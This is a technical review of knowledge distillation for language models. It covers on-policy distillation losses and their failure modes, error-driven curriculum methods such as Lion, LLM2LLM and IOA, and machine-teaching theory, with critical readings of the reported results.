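$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{data}}\big[D(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[D(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer and $D(y \mid x)$ is the gap between teacher and student, averaged over the prefixes of the answer. The first term uses recorded answers and the second uses answers from the current student. At each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of student answers with probability $\lambda$ and a batch of recorded answers otherwise, then updates the student to reduce the gap on that batch.

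$D$ can be forward KL, reverse KL or a compromise between them, the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $m = \beta p_T + (1-\beta)p_\theta$ as a blend of the teacher's and student's probabilities, this is

$$\text{JSD}_\beta = \beta\,\text{KL}(p_T \,\|\, m) + (1-\beta)\,\text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, m).$$

The generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence has gradients that behave like those of forward KL when $\beta$ is near 0 and like those of reverse KL when $\beta$ is near 1. Unlike either KL, it stays finite when one model gives zero probability to a token the other might produce.

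Changing the student's parameters changes both its probabilities at each prefix and which prefixes it will reach. GKD simplifies training by including only the first effect in its gradient and treating the student's text as given. Agarwal and colleagues found that this kept training stable and saved computation.

The GKD experiments started with students already fine-tuned on each task and measured how much each method improved them. Averaged over the three student sizes, the improvement from on-policy GKD was 2.1 times that from the usual fixed-input methods on summarising news articles, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic problems. The gains behind these ratios can be small, since in translation the smallest student began at 25.6 BLEU and its teacher scored only 28. A more impressive result is that a student trained on 5% of the news articles, with no human summaries, did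 better than one trained by fixed-input distillation on all the articles and their human summaries. The 5% refers only to the articles, however. The student wrote new summaries of them throughout training, and the teacher had to score them.

The other 2023 method accounts for the effect that GKD leaves out. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, minimise reverse KL over complete answers. In their gradient, the update for the token at position $t$ depends on the sum of log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer, at position $T$:

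$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \log\frac{p_T(y_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}{p_\theta(y_{t'} \mid s_{t'})},$$

where $s_{t'}$ is the prefix before token $y_{t'}$. A token therefore gets a low score if it leads to text that the teacher finds unlikely, even when the token itself looks fine.

This objective was difficult to optimize. The log-ratios are negative on average, so longer answers tended to have lower sums, and the student learned to write very short or empty ones. Small students also produced repetitive phrases to which the teacher gave high probabilities. Gu and colleagues divided the sum by the number of remaining tokens to remove the advantage of short answers. They also drew each token from a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student, much as DAgger's $\beta$ lets the expert act some of the time, and reduced noise by computing the immediate term exactly over the whole vocabulary. On validation questions,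 the full method scored 27.4 for overlap with human answers, compared with 22.3 without the blend and 17.4 without the length correction. The reverse KL still fell during training in both of the lower-scoring versions.

GPT-4 rated the answers of a 7-billion-parameter MiniLLM student, trained with a 13-billion-parameter teacher, at 76.4% of its score for human answers. Fixed-input distillation reached 73.7% with soft targets and 73.6% with the teacher's text, while the teacher reached 79.0%. In a smaller pair of models, Gu and colleagues also measured the excess error that comes from a model continuing its own text. This error kept growing with length in the fixed-input students but stopped growing after about 150 tokens in MiniLLM, which is direct evidence for the exposure-bias account.

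MiniLLM changes both the source of the text and the direction of the KL divergence, so its overall gain could come from either. Later results in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) help separate the two. Jin, Min and colleagues distilled a model with 8 billion parameters into one with 1.7 billion and tested the smaller model on 500 mathematics problems.

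| Text source | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's recorded answers | Forward KL | 63.8% |
| Half recorded, half from the student | Forward KL | 64.5% |
| Student's own answers | Forward KL | 67.2% |
| Student's own answers | Reverse KL | 67.8% |

Most of the gain came from the source of the text. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the first student also trained on hard labels. The gains were smaller on some other tests, and on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, the fixed-input student beat both fully on-policy students by a few correct answers out of 240 attempts.

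### The algorithm in current use

The version that Thinking Machines described in October 2025 is simpler than either 2023 method. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample answers from the student, keeping the log-probability it gave to each token it wrote.
2. Run the teacher over the finished answers to get its log-probability for each of the same tokens.
3. Give each token a score, which is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
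4. Update the student with ordinary reinforcement-learning code, raising the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowering that of tokens with negative ones.

In symbols, the score is

$$A_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

Step 2 needs only one forward pass through the teacher. The student writes the answer, which is slow because each token has to wait for the one before it. The teacher can then compute its probabilities for every position in parallel. The score at each position doesn't depend on how the answer ends, so training can also use unfinished answers.

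Suppose the prompt is again "What is 17 × 24?" and the student writes "17 × 20 = 320 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the total is 388". The correct answer is 408. The probabilities below are invented and cover four of the tokens, treating each number as one token and assuming the two models agree on all the others.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.29 |
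| 320 | 0.50 | 0.01 | −3.91 |
| 68 | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.31 |
| 388 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Nearly all the correction falls on "320", where the mistake occurred. Say the student's other options there were "340", with a probability of 0.40, and one other number, with 0.10. If we applied the update directly to the logits with a step size of 0.1, the logit for "320" would fall by 0.20 and the logit for "340" would rise by 0.16. The probability of "320" would drop from 0.50 to 0.42 and that of "340" would rise from 0.40 to 0.48, so "340" would become the student's most likely number after one update.

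The final answer, "388", is wrong but gets a score of zero, because it is the correct sum of 320 and 68. Thinking Machines give a real example of the same effect. A question describes ice cubes in a frying pan, and the correct answer is zero because they melt. The student, with 4 billion parameters, treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, with 235 billion, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the misleading phrases, so those tokens received large penalties. The wrong final answer received none, since it was entirely predictable from the text before it. Scoring each token therefore helps find where an answer went wrong, which a single verdict of "incorrect" cannot do. But the scores measure only how likely the teacher was to write each token after the student's preceding text, not whether the answer is correct.

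Each score affects only its own token, a simplification GKD also makes. MiniLLM instead gives each token the sum of its own score and all later ones. In the example, "20" would then receive 0.29 − 3.91 + 0.31 + 0.00 = −3.31, a large penalty for a sensible choice that came before a mistake. Such accidents average out over many samples, but they make each update noisy. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that the worst-case bound on the variance grows with the square of the answer's length for separate scores and with its fourth power for summed ones. However, separate scores bias the gradient, because a token gets no credit or penalty for its effect on later tokens. Thinking Machines tried including future scores and saw no improvement.

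The student has to be fairly good before feedback on its own outputs can help. If it never writes a useful token, that token never gets a score, and training cannot reinforce it. On-policy distillation therefore usually follows fixed-input training. Thinking Machines first trained their student on recorded answers to 400,000 prompts, then improved it further with on-policy distillation. They estimate that this second stage took far less computation than adding more recorded answers would have.

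### When the scores mislead

Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low value always corresponds to behaviour the teacher was likely to produce. MiniLLM's repetitive phrases had already cast doubt on this. Fu and colleagues examined the problem in more detail, using a 7-billion-parameter student and a teacher that other researchers had made by fine-tuning the same model on reasoning.

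One study found that most tokens received negative scores. This is partly unavoidable because the average score at a prefix is the negative of the reverse KL, so it can never be positive. The few tokens with positive scores then have a large influence on training, even though many are filler words that contribute little to the answer.

More seriously, the teacher's probabilities become unreliable after unusual prefixes. In one reported example, the student fell into a loop and the teacher gave high probabilities to the repeated tokens, because after enough repetition more of the same is the most likely continuation. In other cases, the student kept checking an answer it had already reached, wrote "wait" again and again, or drifted into garbled text, and the teacher still scored many of the tokens well. The gaps between the two models' log-probabilities also became more extreme later in long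 answers. On-policy distillation therefore provides feedback at prefixes where the student needs help, but that feedback can be worst at the prefixes furthest from anything the teacher would write.

The remaining problem is that two models may split the same text into different tokens. Reasoning models often open their reasoning with the word "think" in angle brackets. In Fu and colleagues' example, the student generates the opening bracket as a separate token, while the teacher would normally generate a token that joins the bracket to the letters "th". The teacher therefore gives the lone bracket a low probability, and the student is penalized even though both models would have written the same text.

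The main remedy is to compare the student and teacher on several tokens at each prefix instead of only the one the student wrote. The method takes the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, rescales each model's probabilities to add up to one over that set, and minimises the reverse KL between them. In the earlier example, the student almost always completes "She went to work by" with "bus". A score for "bus" alone raises the logits for "train" and "piano" equally. If the set contains only the teacher's top two tokens, "bus" and "train", then "piano" is excluded and the correction goes to "train". The method also stops the student from sampling very unlikely tokens, which keeps it away from some of the strangest prefixes, and can mask the special tokens that cause false penalties.

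| Model | Average on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 28.2 |
| Scores for single tokens | 36.4 |
| Scores for single tokens, special tokens masked | 40.7 |
| Teacher's top 32 tokens | 41.7 |
| Teacher's top 32 tokens, special tokens masked | 41.5 |
| Teacher | 56.0 |

Masking a few special tokens produced most of the gain, which suggests that much of the apparent weakness of single-token scores was a tokenizer problem. The new loss added only about one more point. It appeared to help more when training alternated between mathematics and a simulated household task, raising the mathematics average from 34.8 to 41.7. Small changes to the method could undo this gain. Adding the student's own token to the teacher's top 32 gave the best average when the student trained on mathematics alone (42.9), but only 26.9 in the mixed training. Since two of the five tests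 have just 30 problems each, some of these differences may be noise. All versions still scored far below the teacher.

Song and Zheng describe another remedy, AOPD, which leaves positive scores unchanged. When a token's score is zero or negative, AOPD shows the student the teacher's most likely alternatives at that prefix, so the student learns what to write instead.

### Lost variety

Even when the scores are reliable, reverse KL rewards a student for settling on one good continuation. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the loss can stay low while the student matches the teacher's other options poorly. Gu and colleagues had reported almost no drop in diversity in MiniLLM, but they measured the share of distinct four-word sequences in its answers. That measure is weak evidence of whether several attempts at the same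 problem would differ. They also argued that one correct answer is enough for many uses.

Jin and colleagues counted the positions where a model was unsure of its next token, meaning that the entropy of its probabilities was at least 1.0, slightly less than the entropy of an even choice among three tokens. On competition problems, these positions made up 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the tokens from a student trained with on-policy reverse KL. In mathematics, such positions often mark a choice between several valid methods, so a student that has lost many of them may repeat the same failed approach on every attempt.

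They also ran a small simulation without a language model, in which a student learned to match fixed probabilities over 80 options. The student's most probable option changed about 7 times during training with a confident teacher, but 84 times with an uncertain one, where it never settled. The simulation is very simple, but it suggests that single-token scores are a poor way to teach a wide spread of probabilities.

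Their solution is to add forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \mathcal{L}_t^{\text{reverse}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}\big[H_t > \tau\big]\,\mathcal{L}_t^{\text{forward}}$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities at position $t$, and the bracket equals 1 when $H_t$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. They set $\tau$ to 0.8 and $\alpha$ to 1, and computed the forward KL over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. The extra term applies to roughly 15–20% of positions.

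The following figures are averages of their results over six mathematics tests for the largest student, which has 4 billion parameters. The last column shows the share of problems that the student answered correctly in at least one of eight attempts.

| Method | Average accuracy | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-input distillation | 36.6% | 58.0% |
| On-policy, reverse KL | 41.5% | 56.7% |
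| On-policy, with forward KL where the teacher is uncertain | 43.3% | 61.8% |

Ordinary on-policy distillation improved the typical answer much more than fixed-input distillation did, but left the student slightly less likely to solve a problem in eight attempts, as we would expect if its attempts had become too similar. The added term more than made up the difference. It raised the score in the last column by 5.1 percentage points over ordinary on-policy distillation here, but by only 2.4 for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and 1.4 for the 0.6-billion one. People who sample many answers and check them will probably notice the loss of variety, though those who need a single answer from a small model may not.

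### The teacher reacts but does not choose

When the prompts are fixed in advance, the teacher can only score what the student writes. It cannot choose a harder problem, return to a topic the student did poorly on, or skip one the student has mastered.

An obvious extension is to keep the algorithm but use only prompts on which the student does badly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026). They selected 1,034 problems from 8,000 candidates, keeping those that a student with 1.7 billion parameters solved at most 75% of the time. They trained the student on 904 of these under a teacher with 4 billion parameters and tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 competition. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even though the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's throughout training.

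The likely explanation is the same as for the unpenalised "388". Once the student has made a mistake, the teacher's probabilities describe how to continue a text that already contains it. An answer that goes wrong early has few prefixes before the mistake and many after it, so most of the scores train the student to continue from the mistake.

The evidence for this is still thin. Three runs of the same configuration changed accuracy by 0, −7 and −20 percentage points, and the untrained student scored between 40% and 47% in repeated tests. At least one of the eight configurations trained on reference solutions rather than the student's own text. The same code raised a different student's accuracy on school arithmetic from 43.6% to 48.2%, which makes a programming fault unlikely. But that student was weaker and its problems were easier, so the comparison does not show that selecting failures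 caused the harm. In the one run that gave the student correct solutions to copy, accuracy still fell by 11.7%.

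## The case for choosing inputs from the student's errors

Yang and colleagues' student trained on text that contained its own mistakes. Error-driven methods avoid this by having the teacher write the answer as well as the question. Most of them run some version of this loop:

1. Test the current student.
2. Find the questions or topics it gets wrong.
3. Have the teacher write or select new questions of the same kind, with worked answers.
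4. Train the student on them.
5. Test it again and repeat.

Choosing inputs from the student's errors focuses training on the examples that produce large gradients. With ordinary labels, the gradient for the correct answer's logit is the student's probability for that answer minus one. It is −0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and −0.80, or 80 times as large, when it is 0.20. A student that already gives the correct answer a high probability on nine questions in ten therefore learns little from most of a random batch, even though the teacher had to answer every question in it. Machine teaching, a branch of learning theory, studies how much a perfect choice of examples could save. Choosing inputs from errors can also select questions with wrong answer keys, since these produce large gradients too.

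### Generators that search for disagreement

The idea is older than its use in language models. *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (2019) deals with image classifiers whose original training data is unavailable. Ideally, the student would match the teacher on every possible image, but there are far too many. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be $2^{784}$ images of 28 by 28 pixels. The method instead trains a second network, the generator $G$, which turns random numbers $z$ into images. With $T$ and $S$ for the outputs of the teacher and student, the objective is

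$$\min_{S}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\big|\,T(G(z)) - S(G(z))\,\big|.$$

Training alternates between updating the student, which reduces the average difference between its outputs and the teacher's on the generated images, and updating the generator, which increases that difference. Once the student has learned one set of hard images, the generator has to produce others. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) describes how this generator "chases a moving target", unlike an ordinary image generator, which learns to imitate a fixed collection of pictures.

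Nothing in this objective keeps the images realistic. *Enhancing Data-Free Adversarial Distillation with Activation Regularization and Virtual Interpolation* (2021) calls them abnormal examples and notes that the standard method generates data inefficiently. The teacher's output on an abnormal image may be arbitrary, but the student is still trained to match it. Papamakarios's student learned something from random noise, but much less than from realistic images. The approach is still used in *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which keeps the same contest but specifies the class the generator should draw, so each image comes with an intended label.

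### Lion and LLM2LLM

A generator of this kind normally needs gradients that pass through the teacher, which the owners of commercial language models do not provide. In *Lion*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023) replaced the generator with prompts to ChatGPT. They first trained the student, LLaMA with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on ChatGPT's answers to 52,000 instructions. ChatGPT then scored the student's answers against its own for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. It scored each pair twice, in opposite orders, because language models used as referees tend to favour the answer in one position. If ChatGPT's answer came out at least 1.0 points ahead on average, the instruction counted as hard. ChatGPT wrote new instructions modelled on the hard ones. It also wrote an equal number modelled on the easy ones, which added variety and limited forgetting. Three rounds of 6,000 new instructions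 brought the total to 70,000.

The larger Lion student averaged 36.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Vicuna, a model of the same size, got 23.3%, and ChatGPT got 48.9%. Part of Lion's lead over Vicuna is probably due to answer format. The grading used only the first capital letter of each answer, and Vicuna scored 1.2% on a logic task with seven options, below the roughly 14% expected from guessing.

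Jiang and colleagues provided a better test of the idea when they changed the mix of new instructions for the smaller student while keeping the total number the same. The student scored 24.3% on BIG-Bench Hard with only easy instructions, 30.8% with only hard ones, and 32.0% with equal numbers of each. So the choice of instructions mattered a good deal. But the hard instructions also contained more mathematics and coding, which may have helped on reasoning tests whatever this student's weaknesses were. On a set of 80 open-ended questions, the all-hard mix did slightly worse than the all-easy one.

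Finding the hard instructions took far more calls to ChatGPT than writing new ones. Jiang and colleagues made about 450,000 calls for a single student, at a cost of nearly $900. The referee graded every instruction in the pool twice per round, and the pool grew from 52,000 to 58,000 and then 64,000 instructions. Grading therefore took 348,000 calls, roughly three quarters of the total.

Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2LLM*, used a simpler rule for tasks with known answers and few examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a small set of seed examples, then tested it on the same examples. For each one it still got wrong, GPT-3.5 wrote a new example that tested the same idea. They added these to the training set, retrained the student from its original weights and repeated the process for ten rounds.

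| Task | Seed examples | Added examples | Accuracy, seeds only | Accuracy, LLM2LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 74 | 391 | 1.0% | 19.6% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 747 | 2,573 | 21.3% | 30.9% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 7,473 | 14,925 | 36.0% | 41.2% |
| Legal questions (CaseHOLD) | 225 | 490 | 33.9% | 66.5% |
| Legal questions (CaseHOLD) | 45,000 | 5,805 | 87.9% | 88.1% |

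The gains are large when there are few seed examples and shrink as the number of seeds grows. But much of the gain comes simply from having more examples. Starting from 100 arithmetic seeds, a method that had ChatGPT rephrase every example, whether or not the student had answered it correctly, raised accuracy from 1.6% to 18.1%. LLM2LLM reached 23.7% with slightly fewer added examples. On the legal questions, the two methods were only about one point apart. Real examples did better than LLM2LLM's on classifying questions by type (89.2% against 78.8%) but worse on the other four tasks.

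Repeated testing seems to matter more than the first selection. When Lee and colleagues generated all the arithmetic examples at once, five for each seed the student had missed, accuracy was only 16.3%. That run added 490 examples, so the student must have missed about 98 of the 100 seeds, and selecting by its errors excluded almost none of them. The errors could show where to add more examples only in later rounds, after the student had learned some of the seeds.

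### Testing the student skill by skill

A single wrong answer does not show why the student failed. It may lack the skill that the question tests, or a more basic one. The Identifier-Organizer-Adapter method (IOA) that He and colleagues published in 2026 tries to separate these cases by dividing a subject into skills and working out which ones depend on others. The teacher first divides each subject into 25 to 35 skills, such as linear equations or quadratic functions. Both models then answer test questions on each skill $k$. With $P_T(k)$ and $P_S(k)$ for the teacher's and student's scores, the gap is

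$$\Delta(k) = \frac{P_T(k) - P_S(k)}{P_T(k)}.$$

A skill counts as deficient if the gap exceeds 0.3. Suppose the teacher gets 18 of 20 questions on linear equations right and the student gets 9. The gap is (18 − 9)/18 = 0.50, so linear equations are deficient. If the student had got 13 right, the gap would be 0.28 and the skill would not count as deficient.

To find prerequisites, IOA compares the student's score on one skill when it has and hasn't mastered another. Say the student solves 60% of questions on systems of equations when its score on linear equations is at least 90% of the teacher's, but 30% when that score is below 70% of the teacher's. The strength of the dependency is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50. IOA adds a link to its graph of prerequisites when the strength is above 0.3, so the student would learn linear equations first. The strength measures only correlation. A student tends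 to improve at many skills during training, so two unrelated skills that improve together would also look linked.

The method then ranks the deficient skills, weighting each skill's gap at 70% and the average strength of its links at 30%. Only the top 20–30% of deficient skills go into the curriculum, which proceeds in stages and teaches prerequisites first. For each stage, the teacher writes roughly ten examples from every relevant seed question. Its prompts specify short sentences, small steps, a fixed layout and concrete analogies, such as introducing a derivative as the reading on a car's speedometer.

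After each stage, the student must reach at least 90% of the teacher's score on every skill in that stage. In the example, the teacher answers 18 of 20 questions correctly, so the student needs at least 17, since 16/18 is only 0.89. If the student fails, the teacher writes simpler remedial examples on the weak points and the student trains again. He and colleagues report that 86–92% of skills passed the first time and that fewer than 3% needed more than one remedial round. Leaving out the remedial examples lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 15.5% to 14.4%.

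He and colleagues also describe a limit on how quickly the material gets harder, but their published formula instead limits how much easier it can get from one stage to the next. The formula measures difficulty by the student's accuracy, which is higher on easier questions, and caps the increase in accuracy between stages at 15%.

Each skill is probably tested with only a few questions. He and colleagues started from about 3,000 seed questions in four areas and reserved a fifth of them for testing. With 25 to 35 skills per area, that leaves four to six questions per skill. If a skill has five questions and the teacher answers them all correctly, a student with four right has a gap of 0.2 and one with three right has a gap of 0.4, so a single question decides whether the skill is deficient. The student would need a perfect score to pass the 90% rule.

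### What IOA's results can support

The main experiments used OpenAI's o1 as the teacher and Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, as a student. The best of the eight rival methods was MADA, in which the teacher answers each question in several styles. HumanEval tests the ability to write short programs.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.24% | 5.79% | 22.46% |
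| Lion | 48.36% | 9.43% | 28.95% |
| MADA | 52.04% | 13.15% | 33.39% |
| IOA | 55.79% | 15.53% | 40.64% |
| IOA without error diagnosis | 54.23% | 14.92% | 39.87% |
| IOA without ordering | 51.68% | 13.77% | 40.21% |
| IOA without adapted explanations | 54.72% | 15.01% | 36.48% |

Diagnosing the student's errors contributed little. IOA beat MADA by 2.38 points on MATH, and removing the diagnosis lowered its score by only 0.61 points, which still left it well ahead. Ordering the skills added 1.76 points on MATH, and adapting the explanations added 4.16 on HumanEval. The diagnosis may have contributed little because it did not change the material much. In a version of the dataset that also covered the use of software tools, mathematics made up 25.7% of the seeds and 31.5% of the generated examples, and only about 13% of the total shifted between subjects.

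The quality of the seed questions mattered far more. On the 2024 competition problems (AIME), IOA scored 6.29% and MADA 5.54%, a difference of 0.75 points. Replacing the 3,000 seeds with 3,000 selected from OpenThoughts3, a large public collection of reasoning examples, raised IOA's score by 21 points, to 27.52%. Tripling the number of original seeds by adding synthetic ones raised IOA's score only to 11.83%. Someone with a limited budget would apparently do better to find good questions before working on targeting them.

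The baseline scores are suspiciously low. GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, has four options per question, so guessing should score about 25%. He and colleagues report 7.95% for the student before training and 13.74% after IOA. *QVAC Genesis III* (Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports 30.8% on the same test for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer but smaller model, without distillation. Scores far below chance usually mean that the grader could not read many of the answers. If that happened here, the student was more capable before training than its score suggests, and some of the improvement came from learning to present answers in a form the grader could read.

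The results for larger students have a more serious problem. He and colleagues list scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student, taught by o1, under ten conditions on nine tests. On each test, all ten scores equal the 3-billion-parameter student's scores plus the same constant, to within 0.01. On MATH, for example, every score is exactly 2.10 points higher. Separate training runs would not produce such a regular pattern, so the results for the larger student cannot count as independent confirmation.

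The same problem affects the comparison between IOA and on-policy distillation, which would otherwise be very useful. He et al. report that IOA beat GKD on all nine tests and that combining the two did even better on eight. But GKD's scores on eight tests are identical to those listed elsewhere for MADA, which had a different teacher. IOA's scores with the 7-billion-parameter student are also identical on eight tests to those listed elsewhere for the 14-billion-parameter student. We cannot tell from these figures which approach works better or whether combining them helps. A fairer test of targeting would hold the budget fixed, as Kessler et al. did.

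### Turning failures into pretraining text

Vitabile and colleagues applied the idea to pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Their teacher, QwQ-32B, wrote multiple-choice questions from web pages on 19 scientific and technical subjects, and their student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, answered them. When the student was wrong or gave no clear answer, the teacher received its response and explained the likely mistake and how to correct it. When the student was right, the teacher explained why its choice was correct and why each of the other options was wrong. This produced 83 billion tokens from failures and 109 billion from successes.

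They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters from random weights. The comparison dataset, Cosmopedia-v2, is an earlier collection of synthetic text. The second column of results shows the share of answers from which a separate model could extract a clear choice.

| Training text | Accuracy, scientific subjects | Clear answers | Accuracy, easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia-v2 | 20.4% | 72.7% | 20.6% |
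| Explanations of failures | 23.3% | 78.1% | 29.8% |
| Explanations of successes | 30.3% | 99.5% | 47.4% |

The text from successes did better in 18 of the 19 subjects, contrary to the case for error-driven teaching. The extra tokens do not explain this, because the same difference was present when each model had trained on about 25 billion tokens. But the two sets of text also differed in form, and the questions the student got right were presumably easier. Most of the difference in the first column seems to come from form. Both models were right about 30% of the time when they gave a clear answer (accuracy divided by the share of clear answers). Training on text that discussed every option and settled on one apparently taught the model to give a clear answer.

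The model whose mistakes guided the text, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, was also already trained, while the models that learned from the text started from scratch. A new model has none of the first one's knowledge, so there is little reason to expect its needs to match the first one's mistakes. Explanations of failures might be more useful to Qwen3-1.7B-Base itself, but the experiment did not test this.

### A primer in place of new weights

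The student's errors can also guide teaching that involves no training. In *Universal Textual Teaching for LLMs* (Lu and Wang, 2026), the lessons go into a short written guide, the "primer", which the student receives with every question. Both models first make five attempts at each problem, and the method keeps the problems on which the teacher does better. The student then tries these problems in batches of 16, using the current primer. The teacher diagnoses each failure and writes a worked solution, and the method discards solutions that fail the evaluation. After each batch, the teacher merges the lessons from the remaining solutions into a new primer, which replaces the old one only if the student gets at least as many of that batch right with it.

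With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the teacher and the smaller V4 Flash as the student, the primer raised the student's accuracy on KernelBench, a test of writing efficient code for graphics processors, from 9.4% to 48.6%. The teacher scored 19.6% without a primer. On difficult mathematics problems, the student rose from 27.6% to 51.7%, slightly above the teacher's 51.4%. But a single worked example raised the KernelBench score to 39.2%, which suggests that the student mainly needed to see what a valid answer looked like. In mathematics, one example raised the score to only 35.0%, so the primer must have contributed more there.

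Lu and Wang also gave each student the primer made from another student's errors. This is close to a direct test of whether it matters whose errors guide the teaching, because the teacher (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and the method stayed the same. The second student was Qwen3.6-27B.

| Student and test | No primer | Primer from its own errors | Primer from the other student's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, KernelBench | 9.4% | 48.6% | 43.8% |
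| Qwen3.6-27B, KernelBench | 9.2% | 50.0% | 41.2% |
| V4 Flash, mathematics | 27.6% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, mathematics | 34.3% | 62.4% | 60.1% |

In all four cases, students scored higher with a primer based on their own errors than with one based on the other student's, by 2 to 9 points. But most of the benefit came from lessons that helped both students. The advantage may be slightly inflated, because the scores include problems used to make the primers, and each student's own primer drew on problems that student had failed.

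A primer can also do harm. With a primer from Claude Opus 5, accuracy fell by 9 points for Qwen3.6-27B and by 14 for V4 Flash on mathematics problems where the student had already matched or beaten the teacher. Some of that fall would probably have happened without the primer, because a student tends to do a little worse in its next five attempts at problems selected because it did well in the first five.

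### What the loop depends on

All of these methods need a reliable way to tell when the student is wrong. Mistakes in the answer key do more damage here than in ordinary training, because selecting the student's failures also selects mislabeled questions, and their share of the selection grows as the student improves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer recorded, and the student answers 60% of the others correctly. It gets 380 correctly labeled questions wrong and also disagrees with most of the wrong labels, say 45 of them. Mislabeled questions then make up 11% of its apparent failures, compared with 5% of all the questions. If the student improves to 90%, it gets only 95 correctly labeled questions wrong, and the mislabeled share rises to 32%.

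QVAC Genesis III is vulnerable to teacher errors because QwQ-32B wrote the questions, the answer key and the explanations, and human experts have yet to check the explanations for accuracy. In Lion, ChatGPT compared its own answers with the student's without an answer key, so an error it missed in its own answer could easily count as the student's failure. Universal Textual Teaching is safer because it runs the code or compares the final answer with a known one. Lee and colleagues generated new examples only from the original seeds, whose labels did not come from the teacher. When they also let GPT-3.5 build on its own earlier examples, the number of examples added to the arithmetic dataset rose from 471 to 4,302, but accuracy fell from 23.8% to 18.3%. They attribute the drop partly to logical errors that spread from one example to the next.

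The teacher must also be able to solve the problems it sets. With 74 arithmetic seeds, LLM2LLM reached 19.8% with GPT-4-Turbo as the teacher but only 11.8% with Llama-2-70B. IOA's gap score doesn't measure this ability. If the teacher answers 4 of 20 questions correctly and the student 2, the gap is 0.50, the same as if they had answered 18 and 9, even though the first teacher would get most of its own lessons wrong. Lu and Wang exclude problems that neither model solves, which protects the student from bad lessons but also leaves out the hardest problems.

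However, a model that is better at solving problems does not necessarily write more useful lessons. Claude Opus 5 scored 92.5% on Lu and Wang's mathematics problems and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 51.4%, but V4 Flash did worse with the primer from Opus (46.6%) than with the one from V4 Pro (51.7%).

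## How many examples a well-chosen set can save in theory

Experiments on error-driven teaching rarely show how much the choice of examples matters, because the same loop usually adds new examples and changes how the teacher explains them. In theory we can separate these effects. Suppose a student has to estimate a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Points below the cut-off are labelled negative and points above it are labelled positive. The number of labelled points the student needs depends on who picks them.

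### Learning one cut-off

If the points are random, the student learns only that the cut-off lies between the highest negative point and the lowest positive one. With $n$ points, each is about $1/n$ from the cut-off on average. A student that guesses the midpoint has an average error of about $1/(2n)$, and its error exceeds $\epsilon$ with probability about $e^{-2n\epsilon}$. It needs 500 points for an average error of 0.001, and about 1,500 to be within 0.001 of the cut-off with 95% confidence.

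In active learning, the student decides which labels to ask for. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses finding the cut-off as its standard example of how many labels this can save. The student first asks about 0.5. If that point is positive, the cut-off is lower, so the student asks about 0.25 next. Each answer halves the interval that could contain the cut-off, so after 10 questions it is 1/1,024 wide. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives the general formula: $\log_2(m) + 1$ labels chosen this way do as well as $m$ random ones.

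In machine teaching, a teacher that already knows the answer picks the examples. If the answer is a cut-off of 0.37 between negative and positive points, the teacher can show 0.3695 as a negative point and 0.3705 as a positive one. Every cut-off that fits both examples is within 0.001 of the true one. *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (2021) writes the pair as $\theta^* - \epsilon/2$ and $\theta^* + \epsilon/2$, where $\theta^*$ is the true cut-off and $\epsilon$ is the distance between the two points. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) notes that two points are enough however small $\epsilon$ is.

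| Who picks the points | Points for accuracy 0.001 | Points for accuracy 0.000001 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 | $1/\epsilon$ |
| The student | about 10 | about 20 | $\log(1/\epsilon)$ |
| A teacher that knows the answer | 2 | 2 | none |

*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) allows such a teacher to communicate only through examples, so the teacher can't tell the student the number directly. This restriction is natural in distillation, because the student's parameters differ from the teacher's and the teacher's usually can't be copied across.

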